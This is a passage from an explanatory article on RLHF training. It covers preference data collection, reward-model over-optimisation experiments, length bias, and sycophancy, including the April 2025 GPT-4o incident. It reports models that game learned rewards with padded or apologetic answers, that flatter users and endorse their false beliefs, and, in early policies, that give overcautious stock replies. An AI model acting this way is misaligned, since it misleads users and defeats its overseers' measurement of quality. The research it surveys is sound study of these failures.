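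Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked the quality of their writing rather than their choices. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

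The data came in three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The team also collected prompts for PPO. They took 137,000 from the first two batches and had a language model write another 369,000, which were about as useful for training as the human ones.

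#### Weekly retraining

The company collected the third batch because the reward model had been trained on few very good replies and became less reliable at high scores. For about five weeks, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare replies from its best policies, added their choices to the data, and trained a new reward model and then a new policy. It used several policies at once to keep the dataset diverse, because RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied.

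Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the first two batches. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and another using about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Both runs used only helpfulness data, and all other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that collecting comparisons of better replies is worthwhile, but the mixture also included the best-of-16 replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates.

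As the model improved, its responses also became harder to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of human choices in the first batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third.

#### Helpful or harmless

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Models trained on both kinds of data could learn to judge both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportion of each.

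Reinforcement learning brought the problem back. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. Refusing a harmful request is easy to learn and is enough to score well. Because red-teaming workers always chose the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from there, the reward model's training data contained few really good responses to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to change the user's mind. The policies therefore reached the top of the harmlessness scale while their helpfulness could still improve a lot. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this. For future projects, the team recommended asking workers to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

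#### Reward and the square root of KL

For much of each run, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

gain in score ≈ c · √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy and c is a constant for the run. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times as much divergence.

Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size δ to the policy. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the starting point, so it grows in proportion to δ². The reward is normally not at a minimum or maximum there, because nobody had optimised the initial policy for it, so it changes in proportion to δ, and therefore to √KL. They speculate that, as long as this relation holds, training mostly makes the model favour behaviour it was already capable of, instead of teaching it new skills.

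Bai and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with β = 0.001, and thought it might be unnecessary. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points, and a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. If reward grows as c√KL and a policy gained 2 points by the time its divergence reached 100, c would be 0.2. Further drift would then increase the reward net of the penalty until KL = (c/2β)² = 10,000, assuming the relation held that far.

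#### Results

Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard tests. The two largest models scored higher than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it included some.

Anthropic's paper concludes that large models lose almost no ability through RLHF, a more optimistic finding than OpenAI's. But the two teams used different tests. Anthropic's main set did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT's losses persisted. Both teams used HellaSwag. Anthropic's large models improved on it without any pretraining text mixed into RLHF training, while OpenAI's got worse until the team added some. The teams' models and data differed in too many ways to identify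 the cause.

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with an AI model's judgements but still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

### Llama 2-Chat (2023)

Meta began with 27,540 high-quality example answers because its researchers had found that these worked better than millions of examples from other sources. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's, the model's were often just as good, so they moved most of the annotation effort to comparing answers.

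Meta used either the helpfulness or the safety reward model's score as the reward for each answer. It used the safety score if that was below 0.15 or if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The explanation of Ponzi schemes mentioned earlier, which scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, would get 0.98 on an untagged prompt and 0.21 on a tagged one. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta then converted the scores from the range 0 to 1 back to an unlimited scale and normalised them to balance them with the KL penalty.

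#### Five versions and two algorithms

Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF as new comparisons arrived. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it, as in SFT, on the answer the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the large model's selected answers.

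Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from a model that stays fixed until the next version. PPO draws one answer per prompt and updates the model after every batch, so later answers reflect what the model has already learned. *Llama 2* notes that the difference shrinks when a developer repeats rejection sampling over several versions.

Version 3 was worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from version 2. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem in later rounds, although the paper gives no figures.

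In the last round, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. It used a clip range of 0.2, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 512 answers, and took one gradient step on each mini-batch of 64. β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its training took about 18 to 37 hours.

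#### How much the chat model improved

Version 3 was the first to beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety when scored by Meta's own reward models. Those scores might be biased towards a policy trained to maximise them, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The latest version's win rate was lower under GPT-4 but still above 60%.

Llama 2-Chat did less well with human raters than in the automatic evaluation. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting a tie as half a win gives 52%. The human evaluation used different prompts from the automatic one and included no coding or reasoning prompts. Llama 2-Chat did much better against other open models, and its 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna-33B and Falcon 40B.

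None of these results shows how much PPO contributed. *Llama 2* plots PPO's separate gain but gives no number, and its human evaluations compare the finished models with other developers' models. The paper is therefore much better evidence for repeated training on fresh comparisons than for choosing PPO over rejection sampling.

Meta's Llama 2 paper gives a plausible explanation of why comparisons helped. Human-written answers vary in quality, and SFT teaches the model to imitate the poor ones too. A reward model can learn to score such answers low, and in Meta's data the worst answers gradually disappeared from one version of the model to the next. When Meta sampled 25 answers to each of several prompts, it also found that RLHF had reduced variety more for factual questions than for creative prompts.

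### StepAudio 2.5 (2026)

The Chinese company StepFun applied RLHF to speech in StepAudio 2.5, released in May 2026. StepFun started with a text model and trained it on another 2.2 trillion tokens of text and audio. It then made three specialised versions, for transcription, speech synthesis and live conversation, and used RLHF for the last two. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) justifies RLHF on the usual grounds that qualities such as naturalness and emotional fit have no single correct answer.

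Both versions use a generative reward model, which judges each new response against a high-quality reference response to the same prompt. For speech synthesis, the report gives the reward as

r(x, y, y*) = s(GRM(x, y, y*))

where y is the policy's response, y* is the reference and s is a function that rescales the preference score. The reference gives each prompt a fixed point of comparison, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry score lacks.

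For conversation, StepFun added rubrics for qualities that are easier to specify, such as remembering what the user said earlier. It then trained the policy on a mix of single questions and longer dialogues, using a KL penalty and what the report calls a "PPO-style objective". The report doesn't mention a critic, so StepFun may not have used the full PPO setup.

People who talked to the conversation model in a mobile app rated it 10.0 points above the next-best system. On a benchmark of spoken questions and answers, it led by 16.6 points. In a separate speech synthesis test based on 774 prompts, listeners preferred StepAudio to three commercial systems, from MiniMax, ElevenLabs and Google, 67.6% of the time.

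The finished models had strong results, but StepFun didn't publish a comparison with and without RLHF. The conversation model's supervised training was unusually elaborate, with about a million synthetic personas derived from more than 10,000 that people had checked. In its report, StepFun credits this kind of training for the lead in the human evaluation. It doesn't state how many human preferences went into the reward model.

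### Rufus-Air (2026)

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its base model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. RLHF came after seven other stages. Chang and colleagues had noticed that the model's final answers were getting longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and that no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content.

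They collected no new human judgements. The reward came from an open 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so human preferences entered only through that model's training data. For prompts, they considered three public preference datasets, and scored the answers in each with the reward model after removing pairs with empty or otherwise defective answers:

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Average score, preferred answer | Average score, other answer | Difference |
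|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Trial runs then produced three negative findings:

- Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts, including those from defective pairs, noticeably harmed other abilities, especially coding and instruction following.
- With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The tasks were more varied, but the reward model couldn't score the policy's answers reliably.
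- Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

The second finding is surprising because, in the table, the reward model separated better answers from worse ones most clearly on HelpSteer3, yet this didn't make the dataset's prompts good for training. The third finding fits the benchmark results for Skywork's reward models, which scored lowest on precise instructions.

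Chang and colleagues chose 75,815 filtered prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' conversations that grew out of Anthropic's 2022 project. They did not use the recorded answers or preferences.

The run used GRPO instead of PPO and added a length penalty proportional to the excess length. The penalty applied only to answers with a positive score. The released model is the policy from round 29.

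The stage raised the score on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. The scores are win rates against a 2023 version of GPT-4, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The other abilities the team monitored barely changed. The score on one instruction-following test rose from 80.0 to 80.7, while results fell by 1.25 points on one mathematics competition and stayed the same on another.

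The judge rated the model's open-ended answers clearly better after RLHF. However, the official chat version of GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer trained from the same base model, scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3. Chang and colleagues' main results don't include a test of harmful content, although reducing it was one of the aims.

### Who uses the method now

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as products of RLHF. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many comparisons they collect for their current models, what their reward models look like, or whether they still train with PPO and a critic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most detailed public accounts are still their 2022 papers. Even developers who release their models' weights often leave out the details. Chang and colleagues complain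 that the post-training sections of these developers' reports tend to read like product documentation instead of instructions that another team could follow.

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, a model for images and text, is the clearest recent example of the full method. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), a reward model scored answers to general prompts, automatic checks scored the rest, and a variant of PPO trained the policy on both. One critic predicted both kinds of reward. ByteDance initialized the critic from the reward model's weights and trained it alone for 100 steps before updating the policy. The policy generated one answer to each general prompt and four or eight to each automatically checked prompt.

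Meta also continues to train chat models with learned rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of development over 15 months for a social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase user engagement while improving safety and the chatbot's ability to follow instructions. Violations of instructions fell by 78%, and engagement rose strongly over nine months. But in one round, the reward models preferred the new version 70.7% of the time while real engagement fell. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

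PPO with a critic is also still used in training that has little to do with human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports using it with verifiable rewards, but still starting the critic from a general reward model. StepFun used PPO to train an agent that researches and writes long reports, with a language model grading each report against a rubric. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) argues that a critic is especially useful in such long tasks because it can estimate the value of individual tokens. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes how StepFun also used PPO with a critic for a 10-billion-parameter vision model, with λ = 1 and a learning rate 2.5 times as high for the critic as for the policy. *T1* (September 2026) describes an agent for computer terminals trained with a critic as large as the policy.

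These are exceptions, at least where the reward comes from a check. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes methods without a critic as the dominant approach to training on verifiable rewards, because they need far fewer resources. Learned rewards and PPO are therefore no longer always used together. Rufus-Air uses a learned reward without PPO, Step-DeepResearch uses PPO with a rubric, and relatively few recent reports describe PPO with a learned reward.

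| Run | Policy size | Preference data | Source of the reward | Algorithm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.3 to 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 6-billion-parameter reward model | PPO with pretraining text | Labellers preferred the largest model to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 13 million to 52 billion | About 162,000 comparisons | Reward models of up to 52 billion parameters | PPO | Crowdworkers preferred it to professional writers 57% of the time |
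| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 7 to 70 billion | 1.4 million comparisons, plus public data | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | Rejection sampling, then PPO | 36% wins and 31.5% ties against ChatGPT |
| StepAudio 2.5 (2026) | – | – | Generative reward model, with rubrics for conversation | PPO-style, with a KL penalty | 10.0 points ahead of the next-best system in human evaluation of conversation |
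| Rufus-Air (2026) | 106 billion, 12 billion active | None collected; 75,815 public prompts | Open 8-billion-parameter reward model | GRPO with a length penalty | Arena-Hard v2 up 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing |

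## Over-optimisation of the reward model

Over-optimisation, also commonly called reward hacking, begins when further training still raises the reward model's score but no longer improves the answers. After that, the answers often get worse. Researchers call the learned score a proxy because it stands in for what people would think of each answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the true reward must strictly fall as the proxy rises.

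During over-optimisation the reward keeps rising, so the training logs look healthy. A collapsed training run is a different failure, in which the optimisation breaks down and the reward usually falls or swings wildly.

An inaccurate reward model doesn't necessarily cause over-optimisation either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy score that equals the true score plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed and measured from their averages, then

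expected true score = proxy score × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

When the true score and the reward model's error have equal variances, the model ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly, and answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average true score of 1. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the average true score keeps rising with the proxy score. Conversely, a reward model can rank held-out pairs well and still be easy to exploit, because those pairs contain the same kinds of answers as its training data.

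### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Training the policy to maximise these scores makes the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones rarer.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. In the running example about a presentation, suppose a third answer, C, is a long apology with no advice but scores 3.0, while the helpful answer A scores 1.5. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of C against A by exp(1.5/0.2), or about 1,800. Even if the reference model makes C 1,000 times less probable than A, the optimal policy gives C more often than A.

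The errors also tend to grow during training. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those in the reward model's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) says the reward model then has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, which stops being true once the policy writes far longer answers than any in that data.

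### The gold-model experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

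They tested two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, and its KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in the experiments on the penalty itself.

With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

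reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here R is the gain over the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The term with a describes the initial improvement, and the term with b describes the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope becomes infinite there.

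Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came almost entirely from a slower decline. The table shows how much this can matter, using made-up constants with a = 1:

| d | KL | Gold score, b = 0.40 | Gold score, b = 0.35 |
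|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 6.4 | 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 400 | −3.97 | −0.97 |

Reducing b by an eighth raises the peak by 25% and doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs. Early in training, the two reward models look almost equally good.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to it.

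A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level. Surprisingly, the larger policy did not over-optimise any faster. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The methods' results were more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

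The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score, so it did less than its usual justification suggests. It affected the gold score only by making the policy stop diverging from the initial policy sooner, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

The experiments' main weakness is the gold model. Its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike people's, and the proxies shared its GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some of its errors. The setup also can't detect cases where people prefer a worse answer.

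### What later work has confirmed and revised

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models, and still found it after flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

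Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one, in which the largest possible gain is roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the reference model can't help, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy.

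The experiments varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √log M was significantly better than log M. With either formula, returns diminish quickly. If p is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical maximum by only about 11%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the optimal policy. They did not include PPO training or human labels.

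Over-optimisation can start very early in real training runs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, which was unlikely to alarm anyone monitoring the run. This figure may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues', because GRPO software often logs an average per token.

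### Length

The best-documented bias of reward models is towards long answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's gain came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (machine-generated preferences about conversations).

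The researchers sorted answers into groups by length, each covering 20 tokens, and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. Any improvement within a group can't come from a shift to longer answers. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content completely:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared the policies with the SFT model:

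| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every dataset. The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while PPO with the length reward gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and a win rate of 56%. Without a KL penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding content. Longer answers can also be more informative, so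 not all of the growth in length is a fault.

These reward models were weak by current standards. The WebGPT model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices, so the 2% figure shouldn't be applied to today's models. But length remains a practical concern, as Rufus-Air's length penalty shows.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found a likely cause in the preference data, where people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

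This differs from the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If people really prefer agreement, a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement is predicting their choices correctly. Training it on more comparisons of the same kind would make those predictions more accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how optimisation magnifies such a preference. In the notation used here, the optimal policy's rate of agreement with a false belief changes by

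Cov(agreement, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. Suppose that the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. With β = 0.5, agreement rises to 40%. With β = 0.05, it rises to more than 99.9%. If the reference model never agrees, there is nothing to amplify.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the others it made agreement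 less common. Training a policy on these reward models would therefore teach it to agree with the user's mistake in a large minority of cases.

Some sycophancy appears before any reward model is involved. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint sometimes did, including those that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

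### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

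OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

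OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. The explanation does fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, and someone with a mistaken belief has little reason to mark down an answer that repeats it.

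None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

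OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination and personality issues, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The problem persists in the industry. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

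### Stopping on an independent measure

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the answers stop improving, which requires a measure other than the reward. In the legal-reasoning run, accuracy on held-out questions had dropped sharply before a tenth of the training was done. For open-ended chat, the measure has to be fresh human judgements or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. Amazon ran RLHF last and briefly in Rufus-Air for similar reasons.

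*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that stops training automatically based on downstream evaluations. Of the runs it stopped, 98% were over-optimising, and it stopped 99% of all over-optimising runs. Simpler rules, based on the training loss or a fixed point in the run, either stopped 65% of healthy runs or missed more than half of the over-optimising ones. All the runs were simulated, so the results show that the method can work when the evaluations are informative, but they don't measure how informative real evaluations are.

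### Collecting fresh comparisons

New comparisons of the current policy's answers make the reward model's training data once again resemble the answers it has to score. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With one round, the gold score fell below its starting point once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round's comparisons, the same number as in round one, also prevented the worst of the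 decline, so fresh comparisons help even without more data.

Gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, partly because its answers had become less varied.

### Larger and combined reward models

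Larger reward models reduce over-optimisation but take more compute to train and run. An alternative is to combine several smaller models into an ensemble. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

For example, if three reward models score an answer 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4, the mean is 1.4 and the minimum is 0.4. The variance is 0.51, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 1.15. Using the minimum or subtracting part of the variance discourages answers whose scores differ widely, as they often do when one of the scores is wrong.

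With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-n sampling by about 75%, and the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation. In PPO, they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

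An ensemble of reward models only works when its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, but even these members shared some errors, which the policy continued to exploit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, random errors cancel, but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share. If most labellers favour long or agreeable answers, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to favour them too.

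Another option is to change the reward model's design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a redesigned model with a standard Bradley-Terry one in best-of-n sampling. The standard model gave the highest scores to the responses it selected, but a gold model rated those responses lowest. The test went only up to a KL divergence of 5, so it covers much milder optimisation than a long PPO run.

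### Penalising a known bias

Developers can also try to reduce a known bias directly. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, normalising the rewards cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128. The resulting policy still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so removing almost half the length made little difference to the judges' preferences. On the conversation dataset, the same change lowered the win rate to 41%. An explicit length penalty worked on only one of the three datasets, and on the other two the reward did not rise.

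A reward model's bias towards longer answers is hard to correct. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often removed the correlation between length and score, but left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. Data augmentation reduced the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly improved accuracy. Correcting for length still leaves other weaknesses in place. In the 2024 experiments with methods such as DPO, a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

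To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right amount stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the optimal policy as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The penalty needs a second model to detect agreement, and the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors too.

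## Whether PPO training is stable

People who call PPO stable may mean that a training run doesn't collapse, or that a recipe gives much the same result with another random seed, model size or codebase. A method can be stable in the first sense but not the second, because runs that all finish smoothly can still produce policies of very different quality.

### The original case for PPO

OpenAI explained when it announced PPO that plain policy gradient methods are sensitive to step size. If the steps are too small, progress is very slow, and if they are too large, performance can collapse. An older method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), addressed this by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies at every update. But TRPO is complicated, and it doesn't work well with networks in which the policy and the critic share parameters. PPO replaces the cap with clipping, which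 takes only a few lines of code. OpenAI made PPO its default algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well.

The evidence came from simulated robots and Atari games. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues define a robust method as one that succeeds on a variety of problems without new settings for each. They used the same settings for their seven main robot tasks, but different ones for humanoid robots and for Atari. PPO learned quickly on 49 Atari games, winning 30 of them based on average reward over all of training, against 18 for a more complicated method called ACER. ACER won 28 and PPO 19 based on average reward over the last 100 episodes.

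OpenAI also made only a relative claim, that PPO was simpler to tune than other reinforcement learning algorithms. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that reinforcement learning in general has many moving parts, is hard to debug and takes substantial effort to tune.

This case applies to language models only if clipping keeps updates small, the critic stabilizes learning, and settings that worked once will work again.

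### How well clipping limits updates

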